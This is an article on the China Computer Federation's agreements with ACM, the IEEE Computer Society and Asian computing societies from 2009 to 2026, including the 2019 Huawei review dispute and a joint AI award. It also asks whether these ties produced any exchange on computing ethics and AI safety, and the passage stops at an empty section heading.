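# The China Computer Federation's ties with ACM, the IEEE Computer Society and other foreign societies, and their role in exchange on AI ethics

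## The societies and their first agreements, 2009 to 2018

The China Computer Federation (CCF) is China's main professional society for computing. Since 2009 it has signed agreements with the two large US-based societies in the field, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the IEEE Computer Society, and with several societies elsewhere in Asia. Most of their dealings are routine and concern membership fees, conference speakers, translations and prizes. But the ties also bring the societies' leaders together year after year, which creates a possible route for discussion between China and other countries about computing ethics (the duties of people who build and use computing systems to the people those systems affect), AI safety (work on preventing AI systems from causing serious harm through accident, misuse or loss of control) and AI governance.

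It is hard to tell from outside how much of that discussion has taken place, because most of the public record consists of short news items on CCF's own website, some written years after the events. These items can describe a signed agreement, a suggestion one side made at a meeting, and a completed project in much the same warm language.

### The three societies

CCF began in 1962 as a computing committee within China's national electronics society. It closed during the Cultural Revolution, resumed work in 1979 and took its present name in 1985. Its members work in research, teaching, industry and administration, and are organized into technical committees by subject and chapters by city. No individual paid for membership before 2004. By October 2019, CCF (2019) counted more than 60,000 individual members, ten times as many as a decade earlier. That would mean about 6,000 in 2009, but *ACM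 China Nearing Launch*, in Communications of the ACM, reported 15,000 in 2010. The two counts presumably use different definitions of a member, though both show that CCF grew very fast.

ACM is an international society for computing researchers, teachers and practitioners. It runs a large digital library and many of the field's main conferences, and gives the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science. Its members elect a president and a council, and a salaried chief executive runs the staff. The IEEE Computer Society also has an elected president and board, but it is part of IEEE, a US-based engineers' association, and follows IEEE's rules.

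In 2009 ACM and the IEEE Computer Society were both far larger than CCF. *Sponsoring Societies*, a page from the SC09 supercomputing conference, which they both sponsored, listed more than 90,000 members for ACM and nearly 100,000 for the IEEE Computer Society. But the IEEE Computer Society now advertises a community of more than 50,000 professionals, while CCF claims over 80,000 members.

### CCF's independence and its charter

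CCF has presented itself to foreign partners as a non-governmental body, and they have generally taken it for one. In an undated English-language profile, written when it had 55,000 paid members, CCF said that it was "run independently with no funding from government" and that its members chose its boards in open, contested elections.

Under its charter, *中国计算机学会章程*, which a congress of its members adopted on 29 October 2023, CCF accepts the overall leadership of the Chinese Communist Party and undertakes to set up Party organisations and support their work (Article 4). It also accepts guidance and supervision from the Ministry of Civil Affairs, which registers social organisations, and the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the national body that oversees CCF and other Chinese scientific societies (Article 5). Article 45 permits government funding among other sources of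 income.

A change to CCF's charter takes effect only after CAST has reviewed it and the ministry has approved it. Both bodies must also agree before CCF can postpone a leadership election or appoint an officer above the age limit. Anyone who becomes president, vice-president or secretary-general must uphold the Party's line and policies.

None of this shows that the profile was false. Permission to take government money is not evidence that CCF took any, and the charter does provide for a members' congress that elects the president. The charter is also later than every agreement from 2009 to 2018, so it is weak evidence of how CCF worked then. Today, however, CCF answers both to its members and, through CAST, to the state. Its officers work within those limits when they take a position on a matter such as AI governance, even if nobody in government has told them what to say.

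CCF's charter lists cooperation with similar foreign societies among its normal functions (Article 7). It sets no special procedure for this beyond a general rule that activities needing official approval by law must get it. Ethics is not on the list, and the closest the charter comes is a general promise to respect social morality and to build integrity and self-discipline.

### From the first memorandum to the ACM agreement

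CCF's oldest formal tie to a foreign society is with the IEEE Computer Society. The two signed their first memorandum in 2009, according to CCF (2023), which mentions the date in passing in a report on the memorandum's renewal. Such memoranda state an intention to cooperate and usually have no legal force. No 2009 document about the agreement seems to be public.

The IEEE Computer Society treats CCF as a "sister society", though it is less clear when the relationship began. This is a standard status that it also gives to national computing societies in Germany, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. Its *Sister Societies* page, which still included CCF in 2026, gives the benefit for CCF members as a 10 per cent discount on IEEE Computer Society dues. Members of the German, Japanese and Korean societies get the same discount, and members of Singapore's get 20 per cent. CCF therefore joined an existing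 scheme rather than negotiating a special opening between China and the United States.

ACM came next, and its motives are better documented. It had started regional councils for Europe in October 2009 and for India in January 2010. A 20-member council for China first met in June 2010 under Jiaguang Sun, a computer science professor and vice-president of the National Natural Science Foundation of China. ACM had fewer than 2,500 members in the country. Yunhao Liu, a computer scientist in Hong Kong, told Communications of the ACM that many Chinese computing professionals did not know ACM and IEEE were different organisations, and that few realised ACM gave the Turing Award. Liu thought ACM would need CCF's cooperation to make progress in China. The council's membership was meant to help secure that cooperation, and all but three members sat on CCF's board or were senior CCF members.

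CCF dates its cooperation with ACM from 2010. It is unclear whether the two signed anything that year, because ACM's magazine mentioned only hopes for close cooperation and CCF's later accounts give the year without naming a document.

CCF dates its tie with the Information Processing Society of Japan (IPSJ), its Japanese counterpart, to 2014 in an account published on the tie's tenth anniversary (CCF, 2024). The tie must have begun after the spring or informally, because CCF does not appear in IPSJ's *2014 年度 事業計画書* (2014), the work plan that IPSJ put before its general meeting on 4 June. The plan lists the IEEE Computer Society, ACM and the Korean and Indian societies as foreign partners, and includes a line about looking for others.

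Of CCF's first agreements, the one with ACM had the most definite terms. On 9 December 2015 CCF (2015) announced that the two societies had signed a memorandum of strategic cooperation, effective from 1 January 2016, covering member services, resource sharing and publishing. The announcement gives details only of the price of joining ACM through CCF's membership system, which was 100 yuan (about 15 US dollars at the time) for CCF members and 50 yuan for student members.

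Smaller units of CCF also made agreements. On 26 December 2018 its technical committee on databases exchanged a memorandum with the Database Society of Japan covering joint activities and the coordination of technical meetings (DBSJ, 2018). Masaru Kitsuregawa of the University of Tokyo, a former president of IPSJ, signed for the Japanese side. CCF (2020) listed Kitsuregawa among its honorary members for work on the link between IPSJ and CCF. The same few people appear throughout the record on both sides, and the ties seem to have depended a good deal on them.

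### What members and leaders got

The agreements gave ordinary CCF members cheap membership of foreign societies. CCF's *Membership Benefits*, an undated page from about 2019, shows ACM membership still at 100 yuan a year and associate membership of the IEEE Computer Society at 65 yuan. By comparison, CCF charged its own professional members 360 yuan in 2023 (CCF, 2023). The page lists fairly few benefits of foreign membership, namely reduced conference fees and newsletters. The arrangement suited ACM and the IEEE Computer Society because CCF recruited members in China for them.

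The more visible benefit was at the China National Computer Congress (CNCC), the annual conference that CCF founded in 2003. Attendance passed 4,000 in 2015, 5,000 in 2016 and 7,000 in 2018. ACM co-hosts the congress and invites senior speakers from abroad (CCF, 2023), and the IEEE Computer Society also invites speakers. According to an earlier account (CCF, 2020), ACM usually recommended a Turing Award winner to speak each year. This was good publicity for ACM, whose connection with the award had been little known in China in 2010, and it gave CCF a famous speaker. CNCC also became the usual place for the societies' leaders to meet, since the foreign presidents were often there anyway.

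ACM also supported the translation of its articles for CCF's monthly magazine, *Communications of the CCF*. These translations could have brought arguments about ethics to tens of thousands of Chinese readers, depending on which articles the editors picked, but no list of them seems to be public. The magazine also took material from other foreign sources. CCF made David Alan Grier, a former president of the IEEE Computer Society, an honorary member for writing columns for the magazine for about five years.

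CCF's *《中国计算机学会通讯》2011年第9期出版* (2011) lists the contents of one issue, including a translation from *IEEE Spectrum*, IEEE's general magazine, about a brain-like computing chip, and an article on the latest Turing Award winner, Leslie Valiant. The issue also carried an appeal from a special forum on integrity and the values of the internet, held that August by CCF's network of young computing professionals over an affair involving the search company Baidu. So in 2011 CCF's members were already arguing in public about a technology company's conduct, but they were doing so among themselves, while the foreign contributions in the same issue were technical or about prizes. A single issue cannot establish a pattern, but this one shows that an interest in ethics at home did not automatically become a subject of exchange abroad.

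ACM and CCF also sent delegates to each other's board meetings. Of all the arrangements, this offered the best opportunity to discuss professional conduct or policy, because boards decide such matters. CCF has recorded the practice but not what the delegates heard or contributed.

CCF and IPSJ mainly exchanged speakers and visits. IPSJ supported CNCC each year, and several CCF leaders, including former presidents Gao Wen and Mei Hong, gave keynote speeches at IPSJ's annual conference. CCF delegations went to Japan nine times in ten years. CCF (2019) gave an agenda for one of those visits, in 2019. Five people from CCF, led by its secretary-general Du Zide, spent two days at IPSJ's Tokyo headquarters learning how IPSJ handled membership, standards, technical committees, periodicals, certification and its national convention. CCF compared the trip to its staff's 2013 visit to the IEEE Computer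 Society. These were useful meetings between administrators, but ethics was not among the topics CCF listed.

### The young scientist award

CCF and the IEEE Computer Society also share a prize for researchers under 40. CCF created it alone in 2010. The two societies later began to assess and present it together, but their accounts differ on when. CCF wrote in 2023 that the joint award dated from 2017. But the IEEE Computer Society announced in *CCF-IEEE CS Young Computer Scientist Award Presented to Three Scholars* (8 November 2016) that the two had presented it that October at CNCC, in the northern city of Taiyuan. Angela Burgess, then the IEEE Computer Society's executive director, called it the first CCF-IEEE CS award.

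The release is the better evidence, since the IEEE Computer Society issued it within three weeks of the ceremony and named the winners. CCF's date could refer to a later formal step or be a mistake. The discrepancy is minor, but it is a reason to be cautious about other dates that come only from CCF's recollection, including 2009 for the first memorandum.

All three winners in 2016 worked on what would now count as AI. Minling Zhang received the award for machine learning and data mining, Gang Pan for applying pattern recognition to human-computer interaction, and Kaiqi Huang for computer vision. The societies were therefore judging AI research together by then, four years before CCF and ACM added a joint award specifically for AI. They judged it on scientific achievement, and could agree on who did excellent work without discussing what the work was for.

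### The missing texts and the question of ethics

The public summaries of CCF's agreements from these years do not mention ethics, safety or governance. This suggests that the agreements may not have covered these subjects, but a summary of a few lines could easily leave out a clause. Neither CCF nor its partners appear to have published the text of any CCF memorandum from the period, so nobody outside the societies can be certain.

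A better clue comes from Japan, where IPSJ has published its memoranda with the IEEE Computer Society in full. The one signed in December 2002, seven years before CCF's first, provided for a reciprocal 10 per cent discount on dues, an exchange of conference schedules, and speeches by each president at the other society's annual meeting when the opportunity arose. It also allowed IPSJ to publish up to 12 articles a year from the Computer Society's periodicals. The *Memorandum of Understanding* in force from September 2024 keeps nearly all of these terms and adds a joint award for young researchers. Neither memorandum has a clause on ethics.

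CCF's arrangement with the IEEE Computer Society had the same discount, and later a similar award, so it probably followed the same model. If so, the model's omission of ethics is enough to explain why the arrangement left it out, without assuming that CCF or anyone else in Beijing excluded it. The model would still have allowed a discussion of ethics if someone had proposed one, since both Japanese texts let the parties hold joint forums and projects on any subject they later agree on.

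Up to 2018, the societies had regular contact but no known commitment to discuss ethics. After that, AI became a political matter and the societies began to mention its social effects. Three questions help in interpreting each event from those later years.

1. **Did the societies meet?** CCF's news items usually answer this well, with dates, names and often a photograph.
2. **Was ethics, safety or governance on the agenda?** A general phrase about the effects of technology is weak evidence, and a titled session or a named speaker is much better. Research integrity, meaning honest conduct in research and publishing, counts only in part, since a society can be strict about plagiarism and have no view on what AI systems do to people.
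3. **Did anything come of it?** This could be a joint statement, a working group, a publication, or just a second meeting on the same subject. An exchange channel, in the sense of a recurring arrangement in which representatives of both sides discuss a stated subject and leave some record of it, needs at least the last of these.

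## The Huawei dispute, the joint AI award and CCF's ethics committee, 2019 to 2022

On 16 May 2019 the US Commerce Department added Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, and 68 of its affiliates to its Entity List, which meant that exporters needed a licence to send them certain US goods and technology. The decision did not directly affect CCF, which continued to make agreements with American organisations. On 21 May it signed a memorandum with the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a US-based research society (CCF, 2019).

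IEEE was in a harder position, because Huawei engineers reviewed and edited papers for its journals. In guidance issued on 22 May, IEEE (2019) explained that as a New York corporation it had to obey US export rules. The rules cover technical information as well as goods, so an email or a conversation can count as an export, and violators risk heavy fines or prison.

The rules exempt information that is open to the public, so IEEE let Huawei staff remain members, subscribe to its journals, submit papers and speak at open conferences. But manuscripts under review are confidential, so IEEE barred Huawei staff from seeing other people's submissions before acceptance. In practice, this stopped them from reviewing or editing papers. IEEE also kept them out of closed technical discussions, though they could still attend leadership meetings about elections or logistics.

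Most Chinese researchers seem to have learned of this a week later. On 29 May, *Science without borders* (Guo and Pan, 2019) reported that an internal IEEE email was circulating on the social media site Weibo. According to an attached document, Huawei employees could stay on editorial boards but could not handle papers until the US government took the company off the list.

Zhang Haixia, a professor at Peking University, wrote that day to IEEE's president-elect, Toshio Fukuda. Zhang promised to leave several IEEE editorial boards until the organisation restored "our common professional integrity", according to Sixth Tone's *Chinese Scholars Protest as Trade Tensions Spill Into Academia* (2019). Zhou Zhihua, who led the AI school at Nanjing University, accused IEEE of interfering with academia.

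IEEE then confirmed the bar. Reports date the confirmation to 29 or 30 May, probably because of the time difference between the United States and China. *IEEE声明* (嗜橙, 2019) reproduces a Chinese text of the statement, in which IEEE gave the same legal reason and stressed how much Huawei staff could still do.

### What CCF suspended

CCF responded on 30 May. It announced that it would "temporarily suspend communications and cooperation" with the IEEE Communications Society, with immediate effect, as Zhao (2019), in *China’s Leading Computer Science Research Group Tells Members to Stay Away*, reported. It also recommended that its members submit no papers to conferences or journals led by that society and take no part in its academic activities, including reviewing. (CCF made a similar appeal in March 2026, against the AI conference NeurIPS.)

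Meng reports in *China computer research body cuts ties with IEEE in protest* that CCF also threatened to delete some IEEE journals from its list of recommended publications, which it had updated only a month earlier. The 2019 edition placed five journals on computer architecture and related subjects in the top class, and ACM or IEEE published all five. A broad boycott would have deprived Chinese researchers of some of the journals that their own society rated highest.

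CCF suspended cooperation with the IEEE Communications Society but not with the IEEE Computer Society. Both are member societies of IEEE. In October 2019, CCF (2019) announced that year's winners of its joint young scientist award with the Computer Society. Meng's headline wrongly said CCF was cutting ties with IEEE as a whole, and other press reports wrongly described the Communications Society as IEEE's publishing division.

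CCF's decision to target the Communications Society is hard to reconcile with its argument, because IEEE headquarters imposed the bar and applied it to the Computer Society too. CCF may have blamed the Communications Society because of how the instruction reached Chinese editors. It may also have wanted to protest without losing its oldest foreign partner. Its reported statements do not confirm either explanation.

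CCF objected on grounds of academic principle. It said it had regarded IEEE as an open international community, and that the Communications Society had now restricted its members "on the grounds of local laws", as Horwitz reported for Reuters. In CCF's view this violated the open, equal and non-political character of an international academic body.

Du Zide, CCF's secretary-general, made the same case to the Chinese news outlet The Paper, saying that registration in the United States could not justify keeping scholars out of academic activities. Du accepted that the suspension might affect individual experts' contributions but thought CCF needed "the courage to say no". CGTN, China's state-run international broadcaster, reported these remarks in *China Computer Federation to cut ties with division of IEEE* and added that CCF planned a seminar on the issue. No account of the seminar seems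 to be public.

CCF fairly complained that the bar shut out reviewers because of their employer, regardless of what they had done. But IEEE could not answer a threat of prosecution by appealing to principle, and CCF did not explain in its reported statements how IEEE could have kept Huawei's reviewers without breaking the law as IEEE then understood it. Both organizations needed to know whether US law really required the bar, and only the US government could tell them.

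### The reversal

IEEE lifted its bar on Huawei employees within days. On 31 May, Chinese media quoted Fukuda disowning the decision and saying it went against the academic community's fundamental values. On 2 June, IEEE (2019) replaced its guidance and allowed Huawei employees to edit and review again. In *A message from the IEEE President* (2019), José Moura told members that IEEE had imposed the bar to protect them from legal risk and had asked the US government how far the rules applied. IEEE (2019) said in a public statement that the clarification came from the Commerce Department.

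The bar turned out to be unnecessary, as its critics had said, but IEEE lifted it for a legal reason, not the one they had given. It is uncertain how much the protests contributed. The South China Morning Post's *US-based engineering body IEEE reinstates Huawei employees to peer review process* linked the reversal to a strong backlash from Chinese scientists, and Moura acknowledged members' concern. But IEEE had said when it confirmed the bar that it would revise its position if the government clarified the rules. The protests may have made getting that clarification more urgent.

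CCF does not appear to have announced that it was resuming cooperation with the Communications Society. Its English news headlines from April to October 2019 mention neither the suspension nor its end, so they are only weak evidence that cooperation did not resume. CCF had called the suspension temporary, and contact could have restarted without a notice.

IEEE's revised guidance dropped the ban on Huawei staff joining closed technical discussions at planning and leadership meetings, but it still warned members that technical information they emailed to those staff might fall under the export rules. Neither version restricted discussion of ethics or policy as such. Work on AI safety often depends on technical detail, however, and sharing such detail privately could still raise a legal question if a Huawei employee took part. CCF itself did not face that risk and was free to discuss AI safety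 with IEEE.

The dispute was in a sense about professional ethics, since both sides appealed to the duties of a scholarly body, but it concerned fairness among researchers rather than the effects of computing on the public. Washington cited national security to justify its restrictions on Huawei, and neither CCF nor IEEE addressed the merits of that concern in its reported statements. The two societies argued mostly through the press and social media, and there is no public record of a joint meeting about the principles involved.

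### The CCF-ACM Award for Artificial Intelligence

CCF and ACM grew closer in 2020. CCF made Vicki Hanson, ACM's chief executive and a former president, an honorary member for deepening cooperation between the two societies, and together they founded the CCF-ACM Award for Artificial Intelligence.

The first call for nominations opened on 12 August 2020 and closed on 31 August. Under CCF's *Call for Nomination* (2020), a committee drawn from both societies would choose up to three winners a year. Each candidate needed at least three nominators from CCF's leadership or senior membership, or from ACM's senior membership grades. CCF collected the nominations.

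According to CCF's current description, the award is for contributions to the theory, technology or applications of AI, and winners must be resident in China. The criteria do not mention ethics or effects on society. Work on AI safety could qualify, since a method for making a system more reliable could count as theory or technology, but nominees do not have to show any concern for the consequences of their work. The winners up to 2025 are listed below, though no announcement of a winner for 2022 seems to be public.

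| Year | Winner | Employer | Field named in the announcement | Who chose, according to CCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Zhou Zhihua | Nanjing University | Machine learning | CCF-ACM joint committee |
| 2021 | Li Xuelong | Northwestern Polytechnical University | Computer vision and machine learning | CCF-ACM joint committee |
| 2023 | Li Hang | ByteDance | None | CCF's awards committee |
| 2024 | Qiu Xipeng | Fudan University | Natural language representation learning | Not stated; "jointly awarded" |
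| 2025 | Lin Liang | Sun Yat-sen University | Understanding of multimodal content | CCF's awards committee |

The first winner was Zhou, the professor who had protested against IEEE's bar a year earlier. CCF (2020) cited only Zhou's work on machine learning, so there is no reason to read the choice as a comment on the dispute. None of the later citations mentions safety or ethics either.

ACM's part in choosing the winners may have shrunk. For the first two years CCF credited a joint committee. In a Chinese notice for 2021 CCF wrote that the two societies had made the decision, though in its English notice CCF (2021) again named the joint committee. But CCF (2023) credited its own awards committee, and CCF's president appoints all seven members of that committee under the society's award regulations.

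At the 2024 ceremony, CCF's president, the chair of its awards committee and a vice-president of Lenovo, the award's sponsor, presented the award to Qiu. CCF's report of the event (2024) does not name anyone from ACM among the presenters. In 2025 CCF kept the joint name in English but announced in Chinese that its own committee had decided to give Lin the "CCF Youth Science and Technology Award".

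This may just be loose wording, and CCF still describes the award as jointly chosen. The joint committee's membership does not appear to be public, so this cannot be checked. A committee that met every year, with members from both societies, would have had to discuss what counts as good work in AI. If CCF now chooses the winners alone, the two societies no longer have even that discussion through the award.

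### ACM's China Council

ACM also had its own organisation in China, the ACM China Council, which it had set up in 2010 with many senior CCF members. CCF elected Mei Hong, a software researcher, as its president on 20 October 2019 (Peking University, *Prof. Hong Mei Elected to be the President of CCF*, 2019). The ACM China Council described him as both president of CCF and chairman of the council's steering committee in its report of a meeting in Hefei on 27 March 2021. It is unclear whether he held the council post because he was CCF president.

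About 60 experts attended the Hefei meeting, along with officials from several government bodies, including the science and public security ministries. They installed new officers for ACM's local chapter and founded a Chinese branch of its special interest group on embedded systems (computers built into other devices). Alongside the meeting there was a forum on the security of unmanned systems and connected devices. This was the part of the programme closest to AI safety, but the report gives no details of what speakers said.

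Shared leadership made practical cooperation easier, since one person could speak for CCF and help to direct ACM's work in China. But a meeting between CCF and the China Council could consist entirely of people working in China, several of whom held office in both, so dealings with ACM's headquarters are better evidence of international exchange. The council also ran its own prizes, separate from the joint AI award. ACM China Council's *Award Introduction* describes one for rising researchers and one for doctoral dissertations, with recommendations from ACM's Chinese chapters.

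### The ethics committee of 2020

In June 2020, two months before the call for the AI award, CCF (2020) announced a Committee on Professional and Academic Ethics. This went further on computing ethics than any of its known agreements with foreign societies. The committee was to study codes of conduct in computing and related fields, then draft norms for practitioners and organisations, including research institutions and companies that supply products. CCF's board would have to approve the norms before publication.

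CCF wanted the committee to include both ethicists and computer scientists, and appointed a chair from each field. The computer science chair, Chen Daoxu of Nanjing University, had taught and researched computing for nearly 40 years. Chen had also worked on accrediting Chinese engineering degrees and on China's entry into an international body for recognising them, and so had some experience of agreeing professional standards with foreigners.

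The other chair, Wang Guoyu, was a philosopher at Fudan University who directed research centres on medical ethics and on the governance of science and technology. Wang also sat on an advisory committee for Shanghai's national AI pilot zone. CCF's executive board approved both appointments on 27 June.

The plan was ambitious for a membership society, particularly because it extended to companies. CCF can expel members who break its rules, but it has no obvious power over companies that ignore them. A code for companies would have had to rely on persuasion or on the many CCF members they employ.

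The committee does not seem to have published a code, but it may have produced drafts that the board did not approve, or advised CCF privately. According to CCF's *17 Working Committees and their functions*, complaints about members' academic ethics go to a different body, the Committee on Academic Affairs.

There is no sign that foreign societies took part, and CCF named no foreign adviser or partner for its code. ACM would have been an obvious society to consult, since it had completed a major revision of its own code two years earlier. CCF did say that its code would be consistent with "the universal value orientation of human beings", which at least did not present computing ethics as a purely national matter.

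### Three texts on professional conduct

CCF's existing rules show why it needed a new code. Its executive board adopted norms of academic conduct on 3 June 2006 for a two-year trial. The ten short articles forbid plagiarism, inventing or altering data, and submitting the same paper twice. Members must describe their own records truthfully and judge other people's work fairly. They may not accept gifts of money when helping decide awards.

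CCF publishes the names of offenders. It can also expel a plagiarist and refuse readmission for two years, or reject an offender's papers for four years. These rules concern research integrity, and no article covers the effects of computing systems on the public.

ACM updated its code of ethics in 2018 for the first time since 1992, according to Communications of the ACM's *ACM Code of Ethics*. ACM (2018) divides the code into general ethical principles, professional responsibilities, principles for leaders and rules on compliance. Like CCF's norms, it condemns invented data. Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* (2018) reported that the code also calls on companies and their staff to reduce the ill effects of their technology and, where they cannot, to keep some products off the market. Don Gotterbarn, who chaired the drafting group, told Xconomy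 that the code answers "a thousand times" whether to help with something bad for society, and that the answer is no.

A third text, the joint ACM and IEEE Computer Society code for software engineers, dates from 1999. The first of its eight principles is to act in the public interest. Engineers must also serve their clients and employers, but only in ways consistent with that interest, so the public interest takes priority when an employer asks for something harmful. CCF's 2006 norms do not address this conflict. The two societies, CCF's main American partners, agreed on the code a decade before CCF signed its first memorandum with either of them.

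Chinese speakers could read and discuss these codes in their own language. ACM's website carries a Chinese version of the short form of the software engineering code, and *ACM Code of Ethics and Professional Conduct*, a page from the computer graphics conference SIGGRAPH Asia, lists a Chinese version of ACM's general code. These translations don't show that CCF circulated the codes or that its ethics committee used them.

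The overlap between CCF's norms and ACM's code is also weak evidence of influence, because rules against plagiarism and false data are common wherever researchers publish. The committee's plan to write for practitioners and product companies brings it closer to the American codes, but people regulating the same profession could easily arrive at that plan on their own. A draft that cited ACM's code, or minutes of a meeting with the people who wrote it, would be much stronger evidence, but neither seems to be public.

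## Renewed agreements and proposed seminars, 2023 to 2025

The pandemic kept the leaders of CCF and ACM from meeting in person for three years. Visits resumed on 27 July 2023, when ACM's president, Yannis Ioannidis of the University of Athens, came to Beijing. Five people from CCF attended the meeting, including its president, Mei Hong, and its secretary-general, Tang Weiqing. Wang Jia, who ran the international cooperation department at CAST, CCF's supervisory body, also attended.

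According to CCF (2023), they discussed services to members, cooperation at CNCC, the joint AI award and CCF's computer museum, all ordinary subjects for two professional societies. CCF reported nothing that Wang said. Wang's presence shows that CAST followed the relationship at a senior level, so CCF's supervisors would have heard directly anything the two sides said about AI governance. CCF names no CAST official at its next two recorded meetings with ACM, in October 2023 and March 2025.

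In October 2023 leaders of several foreign societies came to CNCC in Shenyang. On the 26th Tang and Nita Patel, the IEEE Computer Society's president, signed a renewal of the society's memorandum with CCF. Patel's delegation included Ray Liu, a former IEEE president, and Hua Ning, a senior director for IEEE in Asia and the Pacific. CCF evidently still dealt with senior IEEE people after its 2019 break with the IEEE Communications Society.

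CCF did not give the new terms in its report of the signing, so they may include a clause on ethics or AI, as may those of the earlier agreements.

### The seminar proposal

Ioannidis met Mei, Tang and three of their colleagues the next day. CCF reported that the two societies "may regularly hold bilateral seminars", partly to address issues arising from the rapid development of information technology. This was the most promising idea of these years for regular talks on the effects of computing.

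This was only a suggestion. CCF gave no date, organiser or list of subjects, and ACM does not appear to have published its own account. The "issues" could have meant AI safety or privacy, but could equally have meant a shortage of trained engineers. Still, the proposal was for repeated meetings, at least partly to discuss problems that technology causes, and the societies' known agreements had neither of these features.

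There seems to be no public record of such a seminar in English or Chinese. CCF's English news lists for January to May 2024, August to November 2024 and May to September 2025 do not mention one, although they cover events as small as a forum on ubiquitous computing in Chongqing. The lists have gaps of several months, and a closed seminar might not have been reported. But a regular series would probably have been mentioned somewhere, so the idea most likely lapsed.

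Ioannidis's next recorded visit to CCF, on 11 March 2025, was a natural occasion to report on the seminars if they had begun, but CCF (2025) did not name seminars or ethics among the subjects discussed. It listed member development, conference organisation, publishing, member benefits, training, the recommendation of experts and unspecified "other aspects".

It seems more likely that the idea disappeared because neither society gave it much priority than because CCF had changed presidents. Sun Ninghui now led CCF's side, but Ioannidis, Tang and Chen Xilin, the head of CCF's international cooperation committee, knew about the proposal and were at both meetings. Chen had chaired the one in 2023.

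ACM's other two representatives in March 2025 were Ma Huadong, the chair of its organisation in China, and Liu Yunhao, that organisation's honorary chairman. Liu had argued in 2010 that ACM needed CCF's cooperation. Ioannidis was the only person there from ACM's international leadership.

### Foreign speakers and AI governance at CNCC

CNCC could give a foreign speaker a much larger audience than a seminar could. CCF expected about 10,000 people at the 2023 CNCC in Shenyang, for 19 invited talks, three plenary forums and 130 technical forums.

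One of the invited speakers was James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford University. CCF's *斯坦福大学James Landay教授作特邀报告,先睹为快* (2023) announced his talk as "'AI For Good' Isn't Good Enough: A Call for Human-Centered AI". In the abstract, Landay argued that AI developers must not only recognise that their systems affect society but also test designs repeatedly with users, involve affected communities early, and try throughout a project to forecast and reduce harm to society. To do this, they would need colleagues from the social sciences, the humanities, and fields such as law and medicine.

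This is the best-documented case of a foreign speaker bringing computing ethics to CCF's congress. But the announcement came a week beforehand, so it does not confirm that Landay gave the talk. CCF also introduced Landay as a Stanford professor, not as a representative of ACM or the IEEE Computer Society. Either society might have suggested the invitation, since both help to find speakers for CNCC. Even if one did, a lecture with no known follow-up falls well short of a continuing discussion between societies.

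ACM's president, Yannis Ioannidis, chose a technical subject for his talk. CCF's *ACM主席Yannis loannidis受邀参会,特邀报告内容前瞻* (2023) gives the abstract, which covers the history of database systems and the challenges that new hardware and machine learning pose for them. MaDgIK's *Yannis Ioannidis' keynote speech at CNCC 2023, Shenyang (China)*, a notice from a research group at the University of Athens, confirms that he gave the talk on 27 October. He and CCF's leaders discussed the seminars the same day.

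At CNCC in 2017, the heads of ACM, the IEEE Computer Society and the Korean Institute of Information Scientists and Engineers (KIISE) also helped to present CCF's awards for college students, according to the Australian Computer Society (ACS), whose own president took part. Other foreign guests may have spoken about ethics in smaller sessions, but the congress's full forum programmes are hard to find for any year.

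The congress met in Harbin in October 2025. Harbin Institute of Technology's *Top scholars gathered to attend the international event* (2025) lists "AI security and governance" among the congress's nine main topics. (The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so the sessions may have dealt with either.) During the congress, the institute's cybersecurity school and its partners, including Shanghai Jiao Tong University, released two reports, one on the security of content that large AI models generate and the other on the development and security of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence.

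The foreign guests that year included Ioannidis and the IEEE Computer Society's president, Hironori Washizaki, though some of the societies' leaders took part online. The institute's account does not connect them with the sessions on governance. Harbin Engineering University's *Successful Conclusion of the 22nd China National Computer Congress* (2025) lists Abdelsalam Helal of the University of Bologna among the invited speakers but does not give the titles of their talks. The three plenary forums were on the digital economy, the future of large models, and embodied intelligence, meaning AI in robots and other physical machines. Safety could easily have come up in the last two. The congress gave CCF's members a place to discuss AI governance, but there is no public evidence that the foreign leaders who took part in the congress joined that discussion.

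### Japan, Singapore and the planned regional association

CCF met more regularly with its neighbours. It began three-way meetings with IPSJ and KIISE in 2015. By 2019 these took place three times a year, according to CCF's *China-Japan-Korea Trilateral Meeting in Suzhou* (2019), and that year's CNCC also included a joint forum with invited speakers.

The societies probably met at each other's annual conferences. IPSJ's report on its activities to September 2025 lists international events at KIISE's congress in June 2024 and at CNCC that October, and a speech by a CCF representative at IPSJ's own convention in March 2025. So the Asian societies could keep up a series of meetings, which CCF and ACM apparently failed to do with their seminars. The report does not give the subjects of these exchanges.

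In an earlier talk, at IPSJ's 2023 convention, CCF discussed diversity within its own organisation. According to the abstract published by IPSJ, it described its committee for women in computing, its network of young professionals and its programmes for less popular subjects. The talk was about fair access to the profession, which is close to professional ethics, but not about how computing systems affect the public.

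CCF and IPSJ met again on 15 March 2024 at Kanagawa University. CCF titled its report "CCF and IPSJ Signed Agreement", but the text describes neither a signing nor any terms. According to the report, the two sides approved of their past cooperation, CCF invited IPSJ to CNCC, and IPSJ invited CCF to its headquarters. They may well have signed a document, but its contents are unknown.

IPSJ's president, Norishige Morimoto, led the Japanese side, which also included Washizaki, who was due to become president of the IEEE Computer Society in 2025. Washizaki could have carried a proposal on ethics between CCF, IPSJ and the IEEE Computer Society, but there is no sign that anyone made one.

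CCF's agreement with the Singapore Computer Society followed on 24 October 2024, during that year's CNCC in Hengdian, a town in Zhejiang province. Tang signed the memorandum with the Singaporean society's president, Sam Liew. CCF (2024) listed academic work, resource sharing and publishing as areas of cooperation, but not ethics or safety. Resource sharing and publishing had also appeared in CCF's announcement of its 2015 agreement with ACM, so CCF may have been reusing a standard list.

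On the same day, CCF proposed an Asia Pacific Association for Computing to the societies of Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Hong Kong. CCF's *Establish APAC with International Societies* (2024) describes it as a non-profit body that academic organisations would join voluntarily. The association would promote research, technology, education and applications, and help people in computing with their careers. Hu Shimin, a CCF vice-president, presented the plan, and the societies' leaders discussed the association's constitution, election rules and academic activities.

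Ethics is not among these stated aims, though "applications" and "academic activities" are broad enough to include it. A permanent association could also have set up an ethics committee for all its members, which would be simpler than adding the subject to several separate memoranda. But the five societies agreed only to promote the signing of a memorandum, and did not sign one or found the association that day.

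There is no public sign that they have founded the association since. IPSJ's report to September 2025 does not mention it. CCF's English news list to November 2026 records separate meetings with all four other societies in October 2026 but no founding. A missing entry is weak evidence, however, because CCF added nothing to the list between mid-January and November 2026, and the list omits even CCF's own appeal against NeurIPS that March. The societies may still be negotiating.

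### Dialogues devoted to AI safety

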